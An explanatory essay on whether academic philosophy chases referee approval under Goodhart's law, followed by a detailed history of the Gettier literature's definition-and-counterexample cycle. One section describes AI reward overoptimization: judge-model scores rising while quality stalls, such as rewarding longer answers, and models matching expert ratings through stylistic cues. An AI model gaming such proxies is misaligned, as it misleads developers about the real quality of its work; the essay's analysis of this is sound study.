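# Does academic philosophy chase referee approval instead of progress, and what would that predict for AI?

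## The charge against academic philosophy and the ideas behind it

Academic philosophy is written by university philosophers, mostly as articles for specialist journals. Editors usually send these articles to expert referees, generally anonymous, who advise on whether to publish them. Some philosophers believe this system has made the profession drift toward whatever referees and editors reward, and that it now produces small fixes to definitions, replies to replies, and puzzles that nobody outside the profession has. C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher at the University of Utah, made a version of this complaint in an interview excerpted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). He said that much of what gets into high-status journals is "fairly technical work on fairly arcane issues", a matter of "micro moves". He added that some of these moves are very valuable, and much of the dispute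 is about how many are.

A recent exchange about harm illustrates the kind of writing the critics mean. Many philosophers hold that an event harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. In an example from Klocksiem (2022), Batman could give Robin some new golf clubs but doesn't. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so this definition counts this as a harm, yet Batman has plainly not harmed him. Erik Carlson had already argued that the definition violates two plausible principles about harm and self-interest. Justin Klocksiem replied that it does not, and Carlson devoted *Reply to Klocksiem on the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2020) to arguing that this defence fails. Klocksiem then proposed a new solution to the golf-club problem, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) replied to it in *Doing Harm*. A year later, in *Pitcovski's explanation-based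 account of harm*, Risberg, Carlson and Johansson (2024) improved a rival definition by Eli Pitcovski and then argued that even the improved version faces a dilemma.

Doctors and judges also need to know what counts as harm, and any of these papers may be right. The complaint is about the form of the debate, which goes from a definition to a counterexample, then a repair, then a reply to the repair, with each paper written mainly for the handful of people who wrote the previous ones.

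### Why journals matter so much

Hiring committees look at publications. LaCroix (2026), in *Publishing, Teaching, and the Philosophy Job Market*, analysed a 2025 survey of current and former philosophy PhD students. Respondents with a permanent academic post had a median of four articles when they first got one. The mean was 5.45 because a few people had many more. Graduates who went on to permanent academic jobs averaged 2.62 publications at graduation, compared with 1.48 for those in temporary academic posts and 0.78 for those who left academia.

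These are correlations, and they don't show that the candidate with the most publications gets the job. Doctoral programmes with the best placement records often had modest publication averages, which LaCroix suggests may reflect their prestige, and publication counts at graduation had not risen over a decade. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Brian Weatherson wrote that a committee facing more than 500 applications will almost inevitably use a filter such as whether the candidate has published anything. He had also hired people with no publications, and thought that past a certain point quality matters far more than quantity. So at least some committees use publications more to screen candidates than to rank them.

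In *Publish or Perish*, Davies and Felappi give three reasons for the practice. A journal accepts an article only if other philosophers think it worth publishing, anonymity removes some sources of bias, and a committee with hundreds of files has to save time somehow. But they worry about what happens once everybody knows that committees follow this practice.

That worry would be easier to settle if philosophy had a ground truth, meaning an independent, accepted answer to check judgments against. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions "conceptual" if they have no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of resolution, but people can make progress on them by debating arguments. Most philosophical questions are of this kind. If a referee wrongly approves a paper on whether a chemical causes cancer, a later study can expose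 the mistake, but if the paper is about free will, only other philosophers can find the mistake, using the same sort of judgment as the referee.

Referees can still do more than guess. Cooper and colleagues think it is easier to evaluate an argument than a conclusion, especially against a background of existing arguments. Someone may have no idea whether utilitarianism (roughly, the view that we should bring about the greatest total welfare) is true, and still see that an objection about infinite amounts of welfare doesn't apply to a version restricted to finite cases. But only other referees can vouch for a referee's skill at this.

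### Goodhart's law

The critics' worry is usually called Goodhart's Law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a conference in Sydney that July. A Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography traces the first mention of "Goodhart's Law" to his paper, where he wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. In a later account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he described it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation.

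The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper about the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes students less as everyone comes to expect it. A more cautious version is that when people use a measure as a target, it tends to stop tracking what they wanted to measure. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something that nobody can measure directly.

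In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways a proxy can fail, and these often occur together. The examples from philosophy below illustrate them but don't show how common each one is.

In the **regressional** variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. Suppose a referee's score for a paper is its merit plus luck, and that merit and luck are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. Papers that score four points above average will then be, on average, only two points above average in merit. A journal that accepts the top scorers still gets better papers than it would by choosing at random, but they are not as good as their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to beat, since anyone who knows how noisy the score is can discount the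 score accordingly.

In the **extremal** variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Among typical drafts, one that answers more objections is probably better. But an author who tries to forestall every objection a referee could raise may qualify the thesis until hardly anything is left of it. This variant is harder to foresee because the proxy can suddenly stop tracking the goal as the pressure increases.

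**Causal.** Someone acts on the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Good journals tend to reject many submissions, so a high rejection rate looks like a sign of quality. Handfield and Zollman, in *Rejection Rates Should Not Be a Measure of Journal Quality*, raise the possibility that philosophy journals try to keep their rates high. An editor who turned away good papers for that reason would raise the rate without improving the journal.

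**Adversarial.** Someone with different goals exploits the proxy. Davies and Felappi discuss the philosopher Michael Huemer's advice to cite as many people as you can, because one of them may be your referee and may resent being left out. If authors follow this advice, a long bibliography no longer indicates what they found useful. Davies and Felappi doubt that most philosophers do this, but they agree that it is the safest strategy.

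How much damage to expect depends on the kind of errors in the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same simple model, in which the measure is the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the law is very weak. If they follow a distribution in which huge errors are more common than huge values of the goal (technically, a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), then among the highest scorers, a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. For philosophy, it therefore matters whether referees are usually slightly wrong or occasionally very wrong.

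### The profession's proxies

Philosophers have at least five proxies for good work.

| Proxy | What it stands in for |
|---|---|
| Acceptance by a respected journal | The paper is worth other philosophers' time |
| Citations | Other philosophers have found the work useful |
| Surviving objections | The thesis is true, or at least well supported |
| Apparent novelty | The paper adds to what philosophers already understood |
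| Apparent rigour | The conclusion follows from premises that deserve belief |

Acceptance partly combines the others. Davies and Felappi quote Huemer, who says a publishable paper needs an idea that the referee finds new, interesting, connected to the literature, and probably but not obviously correct. He says almost nothing meets all these conditions except a point so narrow and so closely tied to recent papers that nobody has made it yet. Davies and Felappi think looking for such a point is the best strategy for getting published, though they don't endorse this as a description of how most papers come about.

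Citations come later and matter more in the natural sciences, although Lisciandra (2025), in *Citation Metrics*, notes that they are becoming important in the humanities too. The last two rows include the word "apparent" because a referee with limited time mostly sees signs: no earlier paper makes exactly this claim, the premises are numbered, and the definitions look exact. A paper can have all of these and still leave its readers understanding the subject no better than before.

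### The argument, step by step

With these pieces in place, the charge becomes an argument with five premises:

1. Philosophers' careers depend on the proxies, above all on acceptance by respected journals.
2. The proxies track philosophical progress imperfectly.
3. Selection on the proxies is strong: many people compete for few jobs and few journal pages.
4. The published output shows the divergence. Much of it scores well on the proxies and contributes little to progress.
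5. The incentives in premises 1 to 3 explain the divergence in premise 4.

If all five hold, academic philosophy has drifted toward referee approval at the expense of progress.

The first three premises describe conditions under which Goodhart's law could have a substantial effect, but they don't establish that it has had one, since the effect is slight under some distributions of error. Premise 4 is an observation about the literature. The critics' favourite evidence for it is the long series of attempts to repair the definition of knowledge after Gettier cases, in which someone has a justified true belief that seems not to be knowledge because it is true by luck. Premise 5 is a causal claim, and it can be false even if the other four are true. Philosophers might have written the same way under quite different incentives, either because the problems lend themselves to it or because they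 enjoy it.

Premise 4 also has its own difficulty, because the critic who judges that a literature has made no progress has no more access to ground truth than the referee who approved it. Both rely on some view of what progress in philosophy would be, such as agreement on answers or a clearer account of the options. People who disagree about that can read the same papers and reach opposite verdicts.

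Some people add a further step:

6. AI systems that developers optimize against the same signals will show the same divergence, and perhaps a worse one.

Manheim and Garrabrant explain the "worse": the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, and AI can supply a lot of it. The referee's role may go to a judge model, an AI model that scores or compares outputs, and its scores can serve as the reward in training. The danger is overoptimization, where the score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a simple example. If longer answers tend to be better because they are more informative, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting for high scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

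Something similar can happen with philosophical arguments. Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind and other areas. They had experts rate the critiques for qualities such as strength and clarity, then tested how closely AI models' ratings matched the experts'. They warn that a model could do well for meaningless reasons, such as recognizing the style of the long critiques they wrote themselves, which are almost always strong.

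Step 6 implicitly assumes that selection on a proxy was the cause in the human case. If the cause was instead something peculiar to human careers, such as fear of unemployment or a wish to please senior colleagues, we can infer much less about machines from the precedent.

### Drift, fraud, stagnation and specialization

The critics use "drift" to mean a gradual change in what a profession produces that nobody chose and nobody needs to conceal. The standard example is Nguyen's own history. He went into philosophy for questions about beauty and the meaning of life, learned in graduate school how philosophers rank journals and departments, and began writing papers that bored him in order to move up. According to 99% Invisible's *The Score*, a podcast episode about his book, nobody told him to care about the rankings; everyone simply talked that way. He calls this value capture, in which a simplified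 and usually numerical version of someone's values replaces the richer original. Nguyen (2024) compares it to buying one's values "off the rack".

Drift can happen without anyone's values changing. If referees accept narrow papers more readily, people who always liked writing narrow papers will get more of the jobs and will later referee the next generation's work.

Catching fraud would do little about drift, because drift doesn't require authors to fabricate, plagiarize or hide anything. An author with two connected ideas might openly publish them as two papers because two count for more than one. Davies and Felappi say junior philosophers behave rationally when they respond to the job market, and they object to reforms that would punish them for it.

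Even without bad incentives, a field can stagnate because its problems are too hard. Liam Kofi Bright's blog essay *The End of Analytic Philosophy* (2021) gives a diagnosis closer to this one, though it is sometimes mistaken for a statement of the charge. Bright calls analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking departments, a "degenerating research programme". He writes that its practitioners can keep generating puzzles for any proposed answer and will never persuade the colleagues who disagree. He mainly blames the failure of the field's grand theoretical programmes and a loss of faith in its projects, and he considers much of the current work in its core areas good. A reader could accept nearly all of this and still reject premise 5.

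Drift is hardest to tell apart from ordinary specialization, because both produce small papers on small points that only people who have read the others can follow. A commenter on Bright's essay quoted Bertrand Russell, one of the founders of analytic philosophy, in favor of such work. Russell thought philosophy had failed to progress because each great philosopher built a system as a single block and the next had to start again. He recommended work that was "piecemeal and tentative", as in the sciences, so that later investigators could use and correct it. Davies and Felappi also grant that nobody can know in advance which minor points will turn out to matter. A paper's narrowness is therefore poor evidence by itself. It starts to support the charge if the author dropped a broader paper to get past the referees, or if small results pile up for decades and nobody builds on them.

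## How the Gettier literature repaired one definition after another

The justified-true-belief (JTB) definition, which the Gettier literature set out to repair, has three conditions. A person S knows that P if and only if:

1. P is true,
2. S believes that P, and
3. S is justified in believing that P.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* explains that truth here means that things are as S believes, whether or not anyone can show it, and that belief means outright belief rather than thinking something likely. The third condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses.

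Edmund Gettier, a little-known philosopher at Wayne State University in Detroit, argued in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) that the three conditions aren't enough. His targets were versions of the definition by Roderick Chisholm and A. J. Ayer. (Philosophers dispute whether JTB had ever been the standard view, and Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for such a definition to British debates of the 1940s and 1950s.)

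Gettier made two assumptions. One is that a person can be justified in believing something false. The other is that justification carries over to what we deduce: if S is justified in believing P, and deduces Q from P and accepts it for that reason, then S is justified in believing Q. His first case then goes like this:

1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
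2. So Smith is justified in believing that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. By the assumption about deduction, he is justified in believing this too.
4. In fact Smith will get the job. He also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know it.
5. Smith's conclusion is therefore true, he believes it, and he is justified in believing it. But he doesn't know it, because his own coins make it true and he has only counted Jones's.

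In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or his friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rental car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Gettier didn't propose a better definition. The obvious thing to try was a fourth condition.

### No false grounds

Michael Clark proposed a repair six months later in the same journal, *Analysis*. Smith's belief about the coins isn't knowledge because he infers it from a falsehood, that Jones will get the job. So Clark required that all of S's grounds for believing P be true, along with the grounds for those grounds, and so on.

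John Turk Saunders and Narayan Champawat replied in October 1964 with a case in which every ground for the belief seems to be true. Yesterday Brown, whom Smith knows to be reliable, correctly told Smith that Jones had always owned a Ford. Today Jones sold the Ford and bought a Volkswagen, and an hour later he won another Ford in a raffle. Smith still believes, correctly, that Jones owns a Ford, but he doesn't know that Jones owns one.

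The raffle case suggests that Clark's condition is too weak. Saunders and Champawat also argued that it is too strong, as did Keith Lehrer in April 1965. In Lehrer's case, Smith believes that someone in his office owns a Ford because he believes that his colleagues Jones and Brown each own one. He knows that Jones does, but he is wrong about Brown. Because one of Smith's grounds is false, Clark would have to say that Smith doesn't know that someone in the office owns a Ford, when of course he does know it.

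The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out in 1967 that Clark had a possible defence against the raffle, though Clark himself seemed not to have noticed it. Smith presumably assumed that Jones would own a Ford today *because* he owned one yesterday, and that assumption is false. But Goldman thought Lehrer's case was fatal.

A natural amendment is to allow false grounds as long as the belief doesn't essentially depend on them. Smith could drop his belief about Brown and still have enough grounds for his conclusion. Turri, in *In Gettier's wake*, gives a counterexample to this version too. Bill sees Monica's dress, takes it to be indigo, and concludes that it isn't scarlet. The dress is actually ultramarine. Bill surely knows that it isn't scarlet, although he inferred this from a falsehood.

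### A causal link

In *A Causal Theory of Knowing* (1967), Goldman diagnosed the problem differently. The fact that Brown is in Barcelona makes Smith's "Ford or Barcelona" belief true, but has nothing to do with why Smith believes it. If Smith had read a letter from Brown with a Barcelona postmark, we might say that he knew. So Goldman proposed that S knows that P if and only if there is an appropriate causal connection between the fact that P and S's belief that P. He meant this to cover only empirical knowledge, since he thought the old definition worked for the rest.

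The connections Goldman counted as "appropriate" were perception, memory, and chains of inference in which S correctly works out how the fact led to the evidence. Suppose a mountain erupted centuries ago and someone later removed all the lava. A century afterwards, another man who had never heard of the eruption scattered lava around to make it look as if there had been one. A traveller who sees this lava and infers that the mountain erupted has a justified true belief, but the eruption played no part in causing that belief.

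Goldman also found counterexamples to simpler versions of his own theory and amended it. Suppose a reporter witnesses an event, the newspaper prints by mistake that it did not happen, and a careless reader overlooks the "not" and believes correctly that it did. An unbroken causal chain runs from the event to the reader's belief, but the reader doesn't know that the event happened. Goldman therefore required the believer to reconstruct the important links correctly. Knowledge of the future was also a problem, because a trip on Monday can't cause a belief held the day before. To solve it, Goldman allowed the belief and the fact to share a cause, such as the traveller's intention to go.

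With these additions the theory gives the right answers about the raffle and the office. In the raffle case, Jones's new Ford has no causal connection with Smith's belief. In the office case, the connection through Jones is enough, even though there is none through Brown.

Some later objections apply only to simplified versions of the theory. Turri takes it to require only that the fact cause the belief. He then imagines a farmer who disguises a dog as a sheep because there is a real sheep in the field. A passer-by sees the dog and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. The real sheep's presence caused his belief, but the belief isn't knowledge. Goldman's full version seems to survive this, since the passer-by is wrong about how the sheep led to what he sees. *Gettiering Goldman* (Stalkfleet 2011) offered new counterexamples to the theory 35 years after Goldman had given it up.

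### No defeaters

In 1969 Lehrer and Thomas Paxson went back to adding a fourth condition to JTB. They noticed that in Gettier cases there is some truth that would ruin the person's justification if it came to light, such as the fact that Jones owns no Ford. They called such a truth a defeater and required that there be none. (They exempted "basic" knowledge, which doesn't rest on other evidence.) Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Lehrer & Paxson* (2013) sets out the definitions they went through. Suppose that evidence E completely justifies S in believing P. On the initial definition, a statement Q defeats this justification if and only if:

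1. Q is true, and
2. E and Q together do not completely justify S in believing P.

Lehrer and Paxson rejected this because of a case in which a professor sees a student, Tom Grabit, steal a book from the library. Unknown to the professor, Tom's mother has said that Tom wasn't there and that his twin brother John took the book. It is true that she said this, and if we add that fact to the professor's evidence, the evidence is no longer good enough. But she is a pathological liar, and it seems absurd that a lie the professor has never heard could stop him from knowing what he saw.

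They therefore added a further clause:

3. S is completely justified in believing that Q is false.

The professor has no view about what Mrs Grabit said, and no justification for one, so her testimony no longer counts against his knowledge. The fact that Jones doesn't own a Ford still counts against Smith's, because Smith is justified in believing that Jones owns one.

Even this had a loophole. Suppose the professor believes, with good reason but wrongly, that he was born in Miami. Now take the statement "I was not born in Miami, and Mrs Grabit said that Tom wasn't there." It is true, and he is justified in thinking it false because of its first half, so Mrs Grabit's lie gets back in. The final definition has one more clause to stop this:

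4. If C follows logically from Q, and E and C together do not completely justify S in believing P, then S is completely justified in believing that C is false.

Misleading defeaters remained a problem. Hauptli quotes a case from the philosopher Jack Crumley in which you watch a priest you know well marry two of your friends. Unknown to anyone there, the bishop has gone mad and denounced the priest as a fraud. You know that your friends are married. But you may also be justified in believing that the bishop hasn't denounced the priest, and in that case the extra clauses don't seem to help.

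One possible repair is to disregard a defeater if some further truth cancels it, as the bishop's madness does here. Turri shows that this change brings back the original problem. In Gettier's second case, the truth that Jones owns no Ford undermines Smith's justification for believing that Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. But the further truth that Brown is in Barcelona gives that belief excellent support again, so the amended definition would count Smith as knowing.

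### Reliability and the fake barns

Goldman abandoned his causal theory because of a case he presented in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), which *The maturation of the Gettier problem* (Hazlett, 2014) credits to Carl Ginet. Henry is driving through the country and sees a barn in plain view. He correctly believes that it is a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road, and he happened to look at a real one. Most of Goldman's readers would say that Henry doesn't know it is a barn. But the barn caused his belief through ordinary eyesight, so the causal theory implies that he does.

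Goldman now proposed that knowing something means being able to tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. In his first version, which covers only perceptual beliefs that don't rest on inference, S knows that P if and only if S has a true belief that P and there is no relevant alternative in which P is false and S would still believe it. A fake barn is a relevant alternative in Henry's district but not in ordinary country.

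Goldman refuted this version a page later. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves often visit the field, and Oscar tends to mistake them for dogs, so the definition wrongly implies that he doesn't know the dachshund is a dog. Goldman's repair was to count only alternatives that would look the same to Oscar in the respects that made him think "dog", which excludes wolves because they don't look like dachshunds. To state this precisely, he represented each situation as an object, a complete set of its properties, and its distance, orientation and surroundings relative to the viewer. His final definition has several nested clauses.

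Goldman left open which alternatives are relevant. For example, the only fake barns might be in Sweden, or there might once have been a single one there that no longer exists. He was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" doesn't settle whether such possibilities matter.

In 1979 Goldman used reliability to explain justification itself, proposing that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Critics objected that there is no principled way to say which process produced a given belief. Turri adds a counterexample based on one of Chisholm's cases. Shep sees a dog that someone has disguised as a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is right, because a real sheep is standing behind the dog. Now suppose that the dog shows itself to Shep only when a real sheep is nearby, and keeps every other sheep lookalike away from him. Shep's method is then perfectly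 reliable, because there is a sheep nearby whenever something looks like a sheep to him. But it would be surprising if this meant he knew that there was a sheep in the field.

### Sensitivity, safety and skill

Robert Nozick's main condition, from 1981, is **sensitivity**, which requires that S would not believe P if P were false. He also held S's method fixed, and required that S would believe P in slightly different situations where it was still true. Smith's belief about the coins fails the sensitivity test. If he had been carrying nine coins, he would still have believed that the man who would get the job had ten. Henry's belief fails too, because if he had been looking at a facade, he would have taken it for a barn.

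Shep's special dog is also a counterexample to Nozick's theory, since the dog would not have appeared without a sheep nearby. The best-known reply is Saul Kripke's, from lectures in the 1980s that he published in 2011. Suppose nobody in Henry's district can make a *red* fake barn, and Henry is looking at a real red barn. If there were no red barn there, he wouldn't believe that there was, so he can know that it is a red barn. But if it weren't a barn, it might be a facade of another colour, and he would still believe it was a barn. So on Nozick's theory he knows that it is a red barn but doesn't know that it is a barn. Nozick had accepted that we can know something without knowing everything we deduce from it, and he used this against scepticism, but it is much harder to accept in Henry's case.

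Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard preferred **safety**, the condition that S's belief could not easily have been false. Safety is an attempt to spell out the idea that knowledge excludes luck, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* finds in one author after another. Smith could easily have had nine coins, and Henry could easily have looked at a facade, so neither belief is safe. Turri notes that nobody has a precise definition of "easily", and that the special dog makes Shep's belief safe.

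Sosa later emphasized the believer's skill. An archer's shot may hit the target because of her skill, or because one gust blew the arrow off course and another blew it back. On this **virtue** account, S knows that P if S's belief is true because of S's competence. The account handles the special dog case well, since the dog deserves most of the credit for Shep's success. It has more trouble with Henry, who is right because he has good eyes and is looking at a barn, so the account seems to imply that he knows. Sosa accepted that Henry has a basic kind of knowledge, while Pritchard came to require both skill and safety.

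Jennifer Lackey objected that virtue accounts were too strict, because they require a knower to deserve credit for having a true belief. In her example, a visitor to Chicago asks the first passer-by for directions and gets a correct answer. The visitor now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Defenders of virtue accounts then had to say how much of the credit a knower needs.

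By this stage philosophers no longer agreed even on the test cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems* notes that some philosophers don't count the fake-barn example as a Gettier case.

### Zagzebski's recipe

Three decades after Gettier, Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, offered a general explanation of why the repairs kept failing. Take any definition on which knowledge is true belief plus some further ingredient X, where X might be justification, reliability or something else. Suppose that X makes truth very likely but doesn't guarantee it. Then anyone can build a counterexample:

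1. Start with a belief that has enough X for knowledge but is false. There must be such cases, because X doesn't guarantee truth. The believer has simply had bad luck.
2. Add a second piece of luck that makes the belief true after all, without changing anything that bears on X.
3. The belief is now true and has as much X as before, so the definition counts it as knowledge. But it is true only because one accident cancelled out another.

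Zagzebski applied this to a definition that adds a moderate no-defeater condition to JTB. In her example, Dr Jones has excellent evidence that a patient has virus X. His symptoms fit no other known virus, and his antibody levels are very high. All her evidence is true, and nothing accessible to her counts significantly against the diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, kept high by the patient's unusual biochemistry. Her belief is therefore false, even though it is justified and undefeated.

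For the second step, suppose the patient caught virus X too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibodies. Dr Jones's belief is now true, but her evidence is the same as before and has nothing to do with the new infection. She has an undefeated justified true belief, but not knowledge. Since all her grounds are true, the case is also a counterexample to Clark's definition.

Zagzebski saw three possible responses to Gettier cases. Philosophers could define justification so strictly that no false belief is ever justified, which few had wanted to do. They could make justification and truth almost independent, so that knowledge would be largely a matter of luck anyway, and accept Gettier cases as knowledge. Or they could add a separate clause about luck to the rest of the definition. Strict no-defeater conditions in effect amount to the first option. If a belief is false, there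 will always be some further truth that would undermine its justification, so only true beliefs can meet the condition.

Several other repairs also rule out false beliefs, and this limits what the recipe can explain. A belief can't have a causal connection with the fact that P unless P is a fact. Nor can a false belief be sensitive or safe, since it is already a case of S believing P when P is false. The recipe doesn't work on these definitions because its first step requires a false belief that meets every condition except truth. Fake barns, red barns and the special dog are counterexamples of other kinds. Zagzebski's argument implies that a definition is certain to have a counterexample if its other conditions allow some false beliefs. A definition that avoids this is still open to any other counterexample that someone can think of.

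For definitions that do leave a gap, the cycle of counterexample and repair could therefore have gone on forever. Each repair changed X but left the gap in place, so philosophers needed only a new story to produce the next counterexample.

Zagzebski's later definition, in *What is Knowledge?*, closes the gap. She defined knowledge as cognitive contact with reality that arises out of acts of intellectual virtue, and on her account something counts as such an act only if it reaches the truth because of the virtue. *게티어 사례와 게티어식 인식적 행운* (2015), a Korean paper on Gettier cases and luck, argues that following the recipe is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing a Gettier case.

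### Williamson stops looking for a definition

Timothy Williamson drew a more radical conclusion in his book *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Everything red is coloured, but we can't define red as "coloured plus something else" unless the something else is just being red. He thought knowledge and true belief might be related in the same way. Knowing something may require having a true belief, even if no list of further conditions can be added to true belief to define knowledge.

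Williamson proposed to start from knowledge and use it to explain other things. For example, he held that a person's evidence is everything that person knows. Philosophers call this approach "knowledge-first". According to Hazlett, one of its central premises is that the Gettier problem is in some sense unsolvable. Williamson could still use some of the earlier work. Hazlett lists him among those who hold that knowledge requires safety, though he didn't treat safety as one part of a definition.

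Not everyone followed him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no attempted solution has consensus support, some epistemologists ignore the problem in frustration, and others assume somebody will solve it one day. Hetherington (2016), in *Gettier problem*, describes growing doubt about whether anyone can analyse knowledge at all and whether the usual judgments about the cases are as secure as they seemed.

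### How large the literature is, and why each step was publishable

The available figures for the size of this literature are rough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to hundreds of articles and sections of books that generalized Gettier's idea. Turri estimates that Gettier's paper, which is about 930 words long, has been cited or discussed thousands of times. Many of those will be passing mentions, so considerably fewer people must have tried to repair the definition. By 1983 there were already enough of them for Robert Shope to fill a book, *The Analysis of Knowing: A Decade of Research*, which Hazlett calls the definitive account of the period.

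The early papers were short. Goldman cites four replies that appeared in *Analysis* within 22 months of Gettier's paper: Clark's, Sosa's, Saunders and Champawat's, and Lehrer's. Together they take up sixteen pages, half of them Lehrer's.

These papers fit Michael Huemer's description of a publishable idea almost perfectly. Each had a clear target, often a definition that another author had stated in a single sentence. Saunders and Champawat named theirs in the title of their two-page note, "Mr. Clark's Definition of 'Knowledge'". One new clause or one new story was enough for a paper. Readers could check the result quickly by imagining the case and asking themselves whether the person in it had knowledge, and a referee needed no data or special expertise to do this.

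This pattern doesn't show why the authors wrote these papers. A short, decisive refutation is worth publishing whatever anyone's motives are. Goldman's papers also fit the pattern less well than Clark's does. He presented his causal theory as a break with the established view that questions about knowledge concern logic and justification rather than causes, and nine years later he published a case against his own theory.

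The quick check also worked much better for counterexamples than for definitions. A referee could see within a minute that Smith's belief about the coins wasn't knowledge, but couldn't confirm that a new definition was correct without checking it against every case anyone might invent.

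## Whether the Gettier literature made progress

How much Gettier's three-page paper achieved depends partly on what it refuted. He is usually said to have overthrown a definition of knowledge that philosophers had accepted for centuries. Turri quotes a textbook in which Laurence BonJour writes that virtually every philosopher seriously concerned with knowledge, from Descartes until the mid-twentieth century, took some version of that definition for granted.

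The philosopher Alvin Plantinga had already remarked in *Warrant: The Current Debate* (1993) that explicit statements of the JTB definition from before 1963 are hard to find, and that it was almost as if a critic had created a tradition in the act of destroying it. If he was right, philosophers spent decades repairing a definition that hardly anyone had believed.

### Where the definition came from

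*The Legend of the Justified True Belief Analysis* (Dutant 2015) develops this doubt into a rival history. Dutant agrees that Gettier refuted the JTB definition but denies that it was the traditional one. If it had been, it would be puzzling that people who look for earlier statements of it usually cite only Plato, Kant and Russell. It would also be puzzling that for over two thousand years nobody treated Gettier-like cases as a problem for the definition, since Plato's *Theaetetus*, one of the most widely read works in philosophy, contains something close to one, in which a jury reaches a true verdict for bad reasons.

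The philosophers whom Gettier attacked didn't think they were defending a tradition. Chisholm "suggested" the definition of knowledge as justified true belief (JTB) in the 1950s, called it "common" in 1966, and called it "traditional" in 1977. Reference works changed in the same way. In a 1960 encyclopedia entry, Gilbert Ryle wrote that the traditional view treated knowledge as an infallible mental state. In 1967 Anthony Quinton wrote in another encyclopedia that the traditional view was JTB and that Gettier had refuted it.

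Dutant proposes that the traditional view was "classical infallibilism", on which someone knows that P if and only if her belief that P bears a discernible mark of truth. A mark of truth is a property that only true beliefs can have, and it is discernible if a sufficiently attentive person can always tell whether her belief has it. Descartes's "clear and distinct" ideas were supposed to have such a mark. Gettier's cases don't refute this view, because Smith's evidence about Jones could mislead him, so he never had knowledge. But hardly any of our beliefs bear such a mark, so the view leads to scepticism. After the Second World War some philosophers found this unacceptable and accepted true belief with good but fallible grounds as knowledge. Dutant dates the change to a 1952 paper by Norman Malcolm, which gives the JTB definition a "shelf-life" of eleven years.

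He presents all this as a bold hypothesis, and he concedes that Frank Ramsey was a clear exception in 1931. Other historians describe the tradition differently, though their accounts don't support BonJour's either. Maria Rosa Antognazza thinks the tradition took knowledge to be a direct grasp of the facts, which can't be a kind of belief. Robert Pasnau thinks most earlier philosophers were describing an ideal for inquiry and had little interest in defining knowledge.

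Verhaegh examined nine English-language epistemology textbooks published before Gettier's paper, from 1899 to 1959, and found that they rarely tried to define knowledge. The definitions they did give were usually of knowledge of things rather than knowledge that something is so, and many of their authors held that a person who knows something doesn't believe it at all. This changed after 1945, when philosophers arguing about logical positivism (roughly, the view that a statement about the world has meaning only if experience could verify it) turned back to knowledge. Ayer proposed a definition close to JTB in a 1947 lecture, and A. D. Woozley published another in 1949.

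Malcolm contributed the method. In his 1952 paper he imagined that you and some friends are deciding whether to walk in a gorge that might be dry. You say you believe there will be water, though you have no particular reason to think so, and you turn out to be right. We wouldn't say you knew. But if you had remembered that it rained three days ago, and that water usually flows for at least that long after rain, we would be inclined to say you did. Malcolm inferred that knowledge requires a reason. Gettier was a graduate student at Cornell, where Malcolm directed the graduate programme, and in the preface to his 1961 dissertation he named Malcolm as the dominant influence on him.

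Verhaegh also took papers with "know" or a related word in the title from seven journals between 1946 and 1962, and mapped which authors they cited together. Ayer, Malcolm and Woozley were among the most cited, and Ayer was near the centre of the map. The map leaves out papers with other titles and citations made in books, and a citation shows attention rather than agreement. The printed definitions are better evidence, as is Ryle's 1952 remark that there was "quite a vogue" for saying that to know something is to believe it truly and have reasons for it.

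The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now says it is "a bit of a convenient fiction" that philosophers ever widely accepted the "traditional" analysis, and adds that the analysis was articulated mostly by people attacking it. Verhaegh's findings fit the first claim better than the second, since Ayer and Woozley were arguing for definitions of this kind well before Gettier. Philosophers in the Gettier literature were attacking a view that others had actually defended, but they greatly exaggerated its age.

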